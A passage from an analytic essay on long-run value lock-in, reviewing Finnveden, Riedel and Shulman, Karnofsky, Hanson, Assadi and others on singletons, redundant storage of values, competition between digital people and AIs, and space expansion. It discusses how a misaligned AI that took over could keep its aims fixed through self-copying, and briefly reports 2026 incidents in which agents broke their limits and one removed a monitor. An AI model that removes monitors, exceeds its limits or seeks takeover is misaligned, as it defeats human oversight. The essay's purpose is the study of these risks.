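Karnofsky's series lacked a technical report on this point. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later wrote the closest thing to one, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper is not an independent check on Karnofsky's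 work, because Shulman had also influenced his series and the paper grew partly out of a draft that Riedel, a physicist, wrote while working at Open Philanthropy.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict things like the weather. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in when the observer goes from being notably uncertain about its outcome to seeing far fewer outcomes as likely. Values are locked in when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than once seemed possible and are very unlikely to adopt any others for at least millions of years.

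A society can last a long time without being locked in. Suppose a dynasty has a one in 1,000 chance of falling each year. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, but practically no chance of surviving for a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million.

Slow change alone does not amount to lock-in, because a society whose values drift too little in each century for anybody to notice could still end up with almost any values after a million years. However, change that the observer could predict with confidence is compatible with lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it, because the eventual outcome is no longer in doubt.

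Their definition also makes human extinction a case of lock-in, whereas Karnofsky's requires a society to survive. His narrower meaning is more useful for comparing the two successors, because a misaligned AI that wiped out humanity might then either keep its own civilisation fixed or go on changing.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. Minds designed to dislike a particular reform might be able to carry it out but never do so. They concede that their own definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who freezes his current opinions from a society that has thought about its values for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

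### Singletons

Most accounts of global lock-in involve a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

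A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or an uploaded person who became superintelligent and took over. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, because together they would act as a single agency.

A singleton need not lock anything in, since a democratic world republic could change its laws after every election. But a bad singleton would not face some of the outside pressures that correct or remove bad governments today, such as invasion, emigration and the example of a more successful neighbour. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that civilisation will eventually form a singleton. He thinks it might then be permanently stable if surveillance and mind control allowed it to stop every internal challenge.

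### Why past regimes did not last

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged for ever. Karnofsky lists several obstacles that stopped them and that technology could weaken.

| Source of change | How it has worked | How technology could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A ruler dies and the successor has different ideas | Digital people and AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop ageing in humans |
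| Generational change | Young people replace their elders and bring new values | If nobody dies and an area is already full, there are few newcomers |
| Limited control | Governments can't monitor or manage everything | AI can watch everyone, and whoever runs a server can control everything on it |
| Natural shocks | Bad weather or shortages disrupt society | Digital people need little except energy and computers |
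| The search for improvement | Governments change things to make people's lives better | Once most improvements have been made, people have less reason to risk a change |

Lock-in would require cutting all of these dangers to almost nothing at the same time, because eliminating only one would make little difference. A regime that faces five independent dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of bringing it down, lasts about 20 years on average. If it eliminates one danger, it lasts about 25. This may help to explain conflicting evidence about ageing that Finnveden and colleagues report. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because so many lose power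 in other ways.

New technology has been one source of change. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, while the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end once a civilisation had invented everything important, which Bostrom calls technological maturity. They might stop mattering sooner if one group became so dominant that no invention could help its rivals overtake it.

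The search for improvement looks like the hardest source of change to eliminate. Karnofsky expects progress to slow as a society runs out of things to improve, which could make its government more willing to keep things as they are. But people who are rich, healthy and immortal could still disagree about what is fair. He also names attack by other societies as a source of change that technology may not weaken at all.

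### Preserving a specification of values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires an institution to preserve a specification of its values, act on those values faithfully, and prevent anything from disrupting it.

Writing preserves values only roughly. The Bible still influences the world, but its writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds, such as emulations of its founders or AI systems that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. Later generations could run a copy and ask it what the founders meant.

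A stored mind is a digital file, so an institution can protect it from random damage by keeping spare copies. Suppose it stores each bit (a single 0 or 1) on 21 separate machines. In any year, each copy has a 0.001 chance of failing, independently of the others. At the end of the year, a program compares the 21 copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. The institution loses the bit only if at least 11 copies fail in the same year. There are 352,716 ways of choosing 11 copies from 21, so the chance in one year is:

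352,716 × 0.001^11 × 0.999^10 ≈ 3.5 × 10^−28

The possibility that 12 or more copies fail adds less than 0.1 per cent to this probability. If the institution stores 10^15 bits for a billion years, it could lose a bit on 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 occasions. The chance that it loses any bit is about 10^24 × 3.5 × 10^−28 = 0.00035, or roughly one in 2,900.

Using fewer copies makes a big difference.

| Copies of each bit | Failures needed to outvote the rest | Expected errors among 10^15 bits in a billion years |
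|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 10^18 |
| 11 | 6 | 460 million |
| 17 | 9 | 24 |
| 19 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 21 | 11 | 0.00035 |

Near the bottom of the table, each additional pair of copies cuts the expected number of errors by a factor of about 260. An institution can therefore make random errors as rare as it likes by keeping a few more copies.

Real hardware is much more reliable than this example assumes. Finnveden made a similar calculation in an online discussion of the paper, after the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage a billion years would require. He used a reported error rate for computer memory of 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day, with a daily majority vote to correct errors. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would still accumulate about a million errors over that time. With five, it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without any.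 To guard against larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a whole machine, he added complete backups in five places, bringing the total to 25 times the original storage.

Trammell asked whether a civilisation would be at a disadvantage if it used 96 per cent of its storage for spare copies. Finnveden answered that it would be if it copied all its data this many times, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would take little storage.

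Both calculations assume that somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing old machines, and that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance each year of an event that ruins all 21 copies at once, such as a fault in the program that counts the votes. Over a billion years, the chance of at least one such event is about 63 per cent, which makes the 0.00035 irrelevant. More copies wouldn't help if they all used the same program. An institution can reduce the danger by using different kinds of equipment in different places, but it would have to know what the copies had in common.

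Sabotage also breaks the assumption, because a saboteur's changes aren't random. If somebody secretly altered 11 copies between votes, the error-correction program would overwrite the 10 unaltered copies and preserve the forgery from then on.

The meaning of a text can change even if its words are perfectly preserved. Suppose the founders write that every citizen has one vote, and a thousand years later a digital citizen makes a million copies of herself before an election. The text doesn't settle whether she has one vote or a million. A stored founder could give an answer, but his answer would depend on who described the problem to him and how.

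### Acting on the values faithfully

Human institutions have to rely on people who also want other things, such as status or a quiet life. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI could eventually be more reliable, because developers could design it to pursue one goal, test it in thousands of simulated emergencies, and perhaps learn to read its thoughts directly. The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke their limits and in one case removed a monitor, show that developers are still far from making AI this reliable.

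The institution would have an easier task than today's AI companies. It would need only human-level AI, so it would not have to control systems much more intelligent than their testers. If it were already dominant, it could use slow and expensive safety methods without worrying about competitors. Its AI would also not have to share its founders' values exactly. For example, a system that prevents people from using weapons of mass destruction could handle a few borderline cases differently than the founders would, as long as it stopped every serious one.

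Keeping the AI faithful would be harder if it had to go on learning. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and experience can change them. If AI values are similar, a system could start out loyal and gradually become something else. For a decision as unfamiliar as the citizen with a million copies, Finnveden and colleagues suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. The institution starts several copies of its original AI, which have had no experiences that could have changed their values.
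2. It gives each copy a different summary of the problem, with the arguments in a different order. The copies can also judge whether the summaries are fair.
3. The copies compare their conclusions and discuss any disagreements.
4. If they still can't agree, the institution chooses an option that is safe, though perhaps not the best. It then keeps its other systems away from whatever argument caused the trouble.

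For routine work, the institution could reset its AI systems often. For jobs that need years of accumulated knowledge, it could have copies with less exposure check each important action. A very cautious institution could stop all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress, so that its AI never had to handle an unfamiliar problem.

In the online discussion, Wei Dai objected that an institution could keep its values perfectly and still go wrong through bad reasoning. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs discovers an argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it convinces the civilisation's AIs because they all share a flaw in how they reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. A majority vote would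 not catch the mistake, because every voter has the same flaw. This is another case of correlated failure, and it is harder to solve here because nobody knows what to look for.

Finnveden largely agreed. He thought that a civilisation could review arguments in many ways and would probably get things right if it was open-minded. Otherwise it could give most of its AIs narrow jobs and let none of them do anything like philosophy, though he thought this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that a civilisation could separate philosophy from other work so neatly, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also argued that the value lost through lock-in matters more than whether lock-in is feasible. If the only reliable method sacrificed 99 per cent of the future's potential value, that loss would be the most important thing to know about it.

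Dai's objection is strongest against a civilisation that wants to keep improving its technology while its values stay the same, and much weaker against one willing to stagnate. A ruler who only wants to stay in power, for example, may not care how much the rest of the future is worth.

### Preventing disruption

Finally, Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and the ability to make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, would face little danger from nature. Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, even a civilisation no more resilient than today's would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because disease would not affect it and it could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive years of darkness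 after an asteroid strike. It would eventually have to leave Earth, which the Sun will probably make uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, but that is plenty of time to reach other stars.

Settlements too far apart to communicate could still keep the same values if each expedition carried an exact copy of those values. When two settlements met again, they could resolve any differences with a procedure that both had preserved since they separated.

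The institution would also have to control everyone who didn't share its aims. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person at all times. Finnveden and colleagues note that hardware with perhaps the power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times today's world economy. The plan depends on computing becoming much cheaper and the world much richer, both of which they expect.

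They doubt that an institution would need to go that far. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival force or escaping into space. Ordinary protest and even free speech might not threaten it, because AI would have replaced the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers need today. People could still have influence if the founders had chosen to let them vote.

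Aliens are the main exception, since they could already be more powerful than the institution when the two first meet. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects any power that dominates Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever" is not really at issue. That is a reasonable correction to the most extreme claims, but a billion years is still about 200,000 times as long as recorded history.

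### Whether anyone would choose it

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in will be feasible and say much less about whether it is likely. They are more confident that values could be preserved and disruption prevented than that AI systems would stay faithful to those values. They know of no convincing objection to AI faithfulness, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

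Two of their conditions could easily fail. Their central claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. They also admit that civilisations which take philosophy seriously might end up with similar values wherever they started, in which case people could lock in a wide variety of values only by refusing to think about some questions.

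Karnofsky gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually. A society that rejects it can still adopt it later, but once it does, it may never be able to go back. If a society had a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing lock-in each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent within 5,000. Digital people running at 100 times human speed would experience 5,000 years in 50 calendar years.

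But the argument assumes that the yearly chance of lock-in stays about the same. A society might get better at resisting lock-in as it learned more about the dangers. If the yearly chance started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the total chance over all future time would be only about 18 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that a society in which lock-in has become permanently unlikely must already have fixed something about itself. That seems right, though what it fixed could be a ban on dictatorship, which is very different from a lasting dictatorship.

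Lock-in could last a million years without anyone planning that far ahead. A government might first secure its power for a few decades, then use that time to develop ways of securing it for a few centuries. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds other developments that could have extremely persistent effects, including widespread space settlement, the first immortal beings and the ability of minds to redesign themselves. He isn't very confident that any of these will happen.

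Leaders could have ordinary reasons to begin locking in a social order. If AI made wars and shifts of power happen many times faster, a human leader might live through centuries' worth of upheaval unless somebody made the world more stable. Rivals who didn't trust each other might also design an AI together to enforce a compromise. And a very rich society could accept the drawbacks of stability more easily, since everybody could still live well.

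### How each successor could stay in place

Whoever controlled digital people's virtual environment could keep their society fixed against their will. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people whose government turns authoritarian and repeals their basic rights. Its leader then reprograms the environment so that nobody can ever remove him. If someone is about to remove him, the program blocks the action or resets the environment to an earlier state.

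The rebels' experience would depend on how much the program resets. If it restores only the leader's position, they remember what they did and can try again, but the result is always the same. If it also restores their minds, they forget the attempt and might repeat it endlessly. In either case, the leader doesn't have to persuade anybody. People outside could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of expansion into space, anyone who wanted to might be light years away.

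The leader's own mind is a weak point in this plan. If he keeps the power to reprogram the environment, his views might change over a million years, and he could then change the society. If he gives up that power, he can't undo his decision even if he comes to regret it. He could have the program reset him too, but then his original self would be deciding for every later version of him.

Karnofsky points out that a community could use the same method to prevent anyone from becoming a dictator or to guarantee basic rights. The method works equally well for good and bad rules, so much depends on who programs the environment first.

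A misaligned AI could preserve its aims more directly, by making exact copies of itself and correcting any errors. Finnveden explains that this would be enough even if the AI kept learning, provided its aims were stored separately from the rest of its mind. If its aims were mixed up with what it had learned, it would also need the resets and checks that a human institution would use.

Copies of an AI might cooperate more easily than copies of a person. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people care about their own happiness in particular, so two copies of one person could come into conflict. An AI that only wants the galaxy to contain as many power stations as possible has no reason to care which copy builds them.

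However, Finnveden and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so applying their argument to misaligned AI is an extrapolation. Their second step depends on somebody having solved the alignment problem. A misaligned AI would exist because nobody had solved it in time, and the AI might not have solved it either. If it built a more capable successor, it would risk giving that successor the wrong aims, just as its own makers did. Exact copying avoids this risk, but an AI that only copied itself would stop improving. It could stay in control without improving if it was already dominant, but probably not if it had rivals.

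So each candidate has an advantage. Digital people's society may be easier to keep fixed, because a controller can block unwanted changes without altering anybody's mind, while an AI's aims may be easier to keep fixed, provided the AI is willing to stay as it is or knows how to build a successor with the same aims. A digital ruler who used loyal AI to run his server would have both advantages.

### Karnofsky's three kinds of long-run future

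Karnofsky divides lock-in into three broad categories. One is full discretionary lock-in, in which a government or coalition has eliminated essentially every source of change and can fix whatever features of society it chooses. Examples are the leader who reprograms the virtual environment and a democracy that makes its citizens' rights permanent. Karnofsky describes the categories mainly in terms of digital people, but a single misaligned AI in control of everything would also fit this one, even though no human would have a say in what it fixed.

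In predictable competitive dynamics, societies control everything inside their borders but can still attack one another. No ruler chooses the outcome, but it may be foreseeable. The most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings might gradually fill the galaxy and do little except gather resources. Karnofsky's definition of lock-in doesn't cover this future, since rulers and borders could keep changing. Finnveden and colleagues' definition does cover it if the kind of being that will win is already settled. Finnveden adds that the rivalry could end if the powers agreed on a permanent compromise or each became too well defended to attack.

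In true dynamism, the future stays open and important events remain unpredictable. Karnofsky thinks people might have to protect this condition deliberately, by preventing the other two outcomes and enforcing some diversity or even randomness. Such a world would need at least one lasting rule, that nobody may take permanent control. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection.

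Karnofsky argues that this century could be the most important of all even if it led to true dynamism, because it could have led to one of the other futures instead. This argument holds only if the dynamism lasts. If a dynamic civilisation could still fall into lock-in 10,000 years later, the decisive moment might come then, and people living now would only have postponed it.

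## Whether competition would prevent lock-in and wear away values

Most of the case for lock-in assumes a government with no dangerous rivals. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2021) objected that Karnofsky had ignored the disadvantages of preventing a society from changing. He argued that a regime that does this will eventually lose to neighbours that don't. If Hanson is right, competition would stop any ruler from staying in power for ever. But it may also leave a future populated by whoever works and expands most, whatever their values.

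### Hanson's objection

A government falls when enough of the people with military power coordinate a rebellion, so totalitarian governments try to stop people from sharing their plans. They control schools and news, hide spies among the population and watch their own officials even more closely. Hanson thinks the expense of these measures has helped bring down many such governments. Contact with other societies makes control harder, since subjects can escape, plot with outsiders or learn that people elsewhere live better.

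He doubts that digital technology would change this much. Whoever runs the computers could read the surface of a digital person's thoughts, but rebels could talk indirectly, and some enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebels themselves. He also doubts that AI listening for suspicious talk would change much. But that argument covers only AI below human level, and *AGI and Lock-in* relies on loyal human-level AI.

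Hanson's objection to the self-resetting virtual world is stronger. Digital people in a competitive economy would do nearly all the work, including building the computers and supplying them with power. A world whose inhabitants only acted out a ruler's fantasy would earn nothing to pay for its defense. Resetting workers would also put a regime behind its rivals. If it restored everybody to their state of 30 years ago, their skills would suit the machines, firms and trading partners of that time, and they would have to relearn everything since then while rivals carried on. Hanson also expects digital workers to have limited careers before younger, more flexible minds replace them, which would bring back generational change even though nobody had to die.

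Hanson makes two exceptions, and he worries about both. A government of the whole civilisation would have no outside competitors, and a local regime could ignore its competitors if defence took far fewer resources than attack.

In the comments on the post, Karnofsky replied that a society may be able to hold some of its features constant without falling far behind its rivals, since modern states have differed widely in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining economically and militarily competitive. Hanson answered that Karnofsky still had to show that one of the two exceptions was likely, and that resetting virtual worlds seemed to have little to do with it. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought that if either exception held, such worlds would make lock-in much more worrying than it is with today's technology. He called the full reset an extreme case and added that a government could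 reset its subjects' minds but keep the results of their research, and so lose less by resetting them.

Hanson is right that controlling a server gives no protection against an army outside it, but his objection applies only to features that make a society less able to compete. A permanent ban on new ideas would weaken a society greatly, whereas a rule about which family holds the throne might barely weaken it.

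### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose a regime's supporters make up 99 per cent of a digital population and double their numbers every year. The other 1 per cent belong to a single lineage, meaning one person's copies and their copies in turn. This lineage spends less on spies and leisure, and multiplies 2.1 times a year. Each year it gains on the rest by a factor of 2.1/2.0 = 1.05, so after *t* years the ratio of its numbers to theirs is:

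(1/99) × 1.05^*t*

After 50 years the ratio is 0.116, so the lineage makes up 0.116/1.116, or about 10 per cent, of the whole population. It makes up more than half after about 94 years.

| Years | Lineage's share if it multiplies 2.1 times a year | Lineage's share if it multiplies 2.01 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 57% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 60% |
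| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

The takeover can happen without anybody attacking anybody or changing their mind. Cutting the advantage to a tenth makes the takeover about ten times slower, but that delay does little to protect a regime that hopes to last a million years.

But no population could double 200 times. Starting from a single mind, a population that doubled every year would outnumber the atoms in the Earth within about 170 years. A population can grow a billionfold in only 30 doublings, and by then the faster lineage would have risen from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Once energy and materials run short, that lineage can increase its share only by taking resources that others hold or would have used. If everyone could keep what they had, its small advantage would not take it beyond about 4 per cent, however ambitious its members were.

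### Adversarial technological maturity

Karnofsky (2021) was also worried about rivalry, for a different reason. *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes "adversarial technological maturity", a world in which rival groups with highly advanced technology race or fight for control of the future. Unlike rivals in a race to build advanced AI, these groups already have the technology and are competing to use it. The groups might be countries or coalitions with digital people, or with AI that does what it is told. Either kind of mind could copy itself without limit.

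Because digital people can be copied, a short head start can be decisive. If two equal countries each grow by 1 per cent a year, starting six months early gives one a lead of about half a per cent. If their digital populations double every month, the same head start makes one 64 times as large as the other. A government that stopped copying for three months to check that its AI was safe would end up one-eighth the size of a rival that had been its equal. Karnofsky fears that faster, less careful groups could soon outnumber everyone else and determine the future of the galaxy.

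The same arithmetic gives each group a reason to attack early. A group that suspects a rival will set up a permanent regime has the best chance of preventing it before the rival multiplies. Karnofsky thinks the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict, because automated research could produce unfamiliar technologies during the war. The war could end with a single digital person and his copies permanently controlling large parts of the galaxy.

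In that case, competition would have produced lock-in. Hanson's objection depends on the rivalry continuing, but a contest this fast might soon have a winner.

### What competition could wear away

If nobody wins the competition, selection could go on for a very long time. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explored futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help future beings multiply.

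In the example above, a tax on copying that cut the faster lineage's growth from 2.1 to 2.0 would stop its share from rising, and a tax that cut growth to 1.9 would make its share fall. But if one country imposed the tax alone, it would only shrink its own share of the world's population.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi calls the broader possibility an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Competition that people set up on purpose, as they may with markets and elections, does not count. Garfinkel's example of farming fits the definition. Farming left people worse fed, but it spread because it supported more of them on the same land, which helped them win fights with hunter-gatherers.

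Competition could affect the long-run future even if it eventually stopped. Assadi points out that it might change what the competitors want, so whoever finally got to choose the future would have values that competition had already shaped. Digital workers might come to enjoy work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. They might also lose traits that did not help them compete, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose conscious experience because it gives them no economic advantage.

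Present-day societies seem to be under much less pressure than this. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. Incomes are now far above subsistence, but a growing population could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also now changes too quickly for selection to produce the most competitive institutions for any one stage, but selection would have time to do so if technology stopped advancing.

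This complicates Hanson's point about resets. A regime would lose most from resets while technology was changing, so one that survived until progress stopped could use them with less loss. But by then its rivals would have had longer to learn which practices worked best. Hanson expects working practices and relationships to keep changing even after technology has nearly stopped changing.

### Superorganisms

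Competition might favour loyalty as well as hard work. In a 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argued that it would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He called these groups superorganisms, a word biologists use for ant colonies.

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 copies of its best worker every month, and each copy does one month's work. If the copies insist on retiring at a hundredth of normal speed instead of being deleted, the firm has 12,000 retired minds after a year, which together use as much computing power as 120 workers. After ten years they use as much as 1,200 workers, more than the 1,000 it employs at any one time. A rival whose copies accept deletion would not need this extra computing power.

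Most people might refuse to be copied on those terms, but one willing person would be enough to start a lineage. Other workers would then find it hard to hold out for better treatment. But Hanson argued that digital people could move between servers as tenants move between landlords, so owners could not demand too much. A commenter on his post answered that landlords treat good tenants well because replacing them is expensive, whereas a server's owner could instantly copy somebody more productive and less fussy.

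A superorganism could also compare its members with a stored copy of the original and replace any whose loyalty had weakened. If loyal groups did better than others, competition would select for a kind of lock-in inside each group. Shulman thought well-coordinated groups might override human values, but might also solve the global coordination problems that lead to destructive races.

### Whether the rivalry could end

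According to Assadi, a world government, strong agreements between the main powers, or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent an evolutionary future, and it is hard to see what else could. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of doing so if the others fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Bringing that below 1 per cent would require a chance of nearly 80 per cent for each. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because a world government could exist and still allow competition to continue.

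In his later post on lock-in, Karnofsky replies to Hanson in much the same way. He suggests that an early leader in AI could pull so far ahead that the rivalry would end. Assadi compares this with Britain, which rose from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. But Britain's output grew about 17 times relative to the rest of the world's, and the same multiple would take a country from 15 per cent to only about 75.

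Even a very rich country might not be able to conquer the rest. North Korea's economy is about one-twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with artillery. Several countries might also accelerate at nearly the same time. Karnofsky's early leader would need a much larger advantage than Britain had, and would have to use it before others caught up.

Karnofsky also suggests that the major powers might divide the galaxy and promise to stay out of one another's territory. They would need a way to make the promise binding, because a side that grew stronger could make new demands, as could happen with a bargain between humans and AIs.

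Bostrom and Shulman have proposed "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement whatever either side later wanted. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design. Assadi cites a discouraging 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament inspection. The code had to look honest to experts but cheat in use. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons that did not exist.

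AI systems might do better by showing one another their code. But Assadi warns that if they resemble today's machine-learning systems, they may find their own workings as hard to read and change as people find their brains.

### Attack and defence in space

A regime that nobody could invade would need neither a treaty nor victory. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, possibly including the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life for this reason. Farmers could not reach them until ships improved. This protection depended on the technology of the time, so a lasting defence in space would have to depend on something that no invention could change.

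Distance might be enough to prevent lock-in. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), a post collected in *Our Future*, Hanson considers wars between civilisations that have reached the limits of technology. A beam fired over a great distance can hit only a target whose position the attacker can predict, so defenders would keep their most valuable equipment moving. The side with more resources nearby would usually win.

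Hanson thinks settlers could spread at about half the speed of light, because a tiny probe can grow into a settlement by using local materials. Armies can't multiply like this while they travel, and sending large forces at more than about 2 per cent of the speed of light might take an enormous amount of resources. At these speeds, settlers could cross the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light years wide, in 200,000 years. An army would take five million years, which would leave the settlers plenty of time to prepare.

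Yet Hanson calls the scenario a nightmare because this advantage might not be large enough. A civilisation with a strong central government could tax its interior and build overwhelming force at the border. Even if it advanced at only 2 per cent of the speed of light, it might conquer all of a neighbour's territory in the roughly 100 billion years before the expansion of the universe permanently separates galaxy clusters. Fear of such an attack could make every civilisation devote much of its resources to defence, possibly for nothing.

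In his exchange with Hanson, Karnofsky argues that lock-in could survive competition as long as rivals found it easier to settle empty space than to attack one another, even if defence were not unbeatable. That condition may hold for a long time, but it fails when the empty space runs out.

Secure borders would also greatly reduce a faster lineage's advantage. Suppose two lineages leave Earth in opposite directions, and one expands 5 per cent faster. The volume each settles is proportional to the cube of its speed, so the faster one always has about 1.16 (1.05^3) times as much space. But if both lineages can go in any direction, the faster one reaches every distant star first, and the slower one gets almost nothing beyond its starting region. An agreement to divide the sky before anyone leaves could therefore preserve values that an open race would eliminate.

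### Whether patient agents could keep their values

Shulman offered another reply in a 2012 blog post, which Assadi identifies as the earliest version of the argument. A group whose values take many resources to pursue can compete as hard as anyone else at first, then act on those values once it is safe from its rivals. Suppose a race to settle space lasts a billion years and the resources last another 100 billion. A lineage that loves art can spend the first billion years only expanding and still have 99 per cent of the time left for art. If it had spent 5 per cent of its resources on art from the beginning, it might have lost nearly everything.

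Competition would then select for patience without favouring any particular long-term aim. A patient art lover and a patient builder of power stations would expand at the same rate and could be very hard to tell apart until the competition ended.

The argument works only if the race ends and the art lover still cares about art after a billion years of acting as if they didn't. Assadi adds that people may not be willing to give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. But if even a few groups were willing, they would outgrow the others, and the result would depend on what those groups valued.

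Digital people would usually give up more by being patient than a misaligned AI would. An AI that wants power stations loses nothing by working without rest for a billion years, whereas digital people may want good lives for themselves during that time. They could send unconscious machines to settle territory for them if the machines would hand it over afterwards, but to ensure that, digital people would need to have solved the alignment problem.

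### Whether the two futures would converge

A single misaligned AI without rivals would escape competitive pressures, and so would digital people under one secure government. Assadi treats a takeover by uncontrolled AI as an alternative to an evolutionary future. But several AIs with different aims would face the same competition as rival digital people. For example, an AI that pursued science for its own sake would have to give up any research that brought no advantage, at least until it was safe from its rivals.

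AIs would probably adapt faster than digital people. Digital people would begin with human brains, including the capacity for boredom, grief and loneliness, and might not want to edit these out even if they knew how. An AI would be less attached to its traits and might redesign itself more freely. But it would still risk altering its aim whenever it changed a network it didn't understand, so the most successful AIs might be the ones that could keep their aim fixed while rewriting everything else.

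If compassion in digital people depends on some of the same processes as grief, a lineage that removed grief to improve its work might also lose some compassion. After enough such changes, its members could resemble an AI built from scratch. Competition might also make AIs somewhat more like people, because keeping promises and cooperating can help a group compete, but an AI could do both without caring about anybody.

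Competition would probably make the two futures more alike in how their inhabitants worked, fought and expanded. Their values would converge too only if competition lasted long enough to change or eliminate the values that set them apart. A clear winner, an enforceable treaty or secure borders could end the competition, and patient groups might keep their values even without any of these. Complete convergence is possible, but it seems more likely that digital people would lose only some human values before the competition ended. How much they lost would depend largely on how soon it ended, and a treaty signed after their values had changed would protect the new values instead of the old ones.

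## Who could shape long-run values in each case, and how

Value-shaping means influencing what the successors to human rule will care about. For an attempt to have a lasting effect, it must succeed now and the change must persist. If a campaign has a 10 per cent chance of changing the first law on digital minds, and the changed law would have a 2 per cent chance of still mattering in a million years, the campaign has a 0.2 per cent chance of an effect that lasts that long.

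In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that the effect must be predictable. If nobody could foresee how an event would change the distant future, people would have no reason to bring it about or prevent it.

The usual objection is that the effects of present choices fade over long periods, with extinction as the one exception. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it looks. He puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation after human extinction at more than 50 per cent, and the chance that aliens would settle this part of space if no species did so at about 50 per cent. If both chances were 50 per cent, this region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly change who lives here, and its long-run value would depend on whose values were better.

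The same goes for an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. People who think nobody can predict which civilisations would be better therefore have no long-run reason to prevent a takeover. This seems right, and it means most people who worry about misaligned AI already accept that some influence on values can last.

### Levers over digital people

Karnofsky suggests in *How to make the best of the most important century?* that it could matter enormously which sorts of digital people come first. They would have a head start in copying themselves and might help write the rules for everyone who came later. Whoever controlled the first working scanner would have a lot of say over whom to copy.

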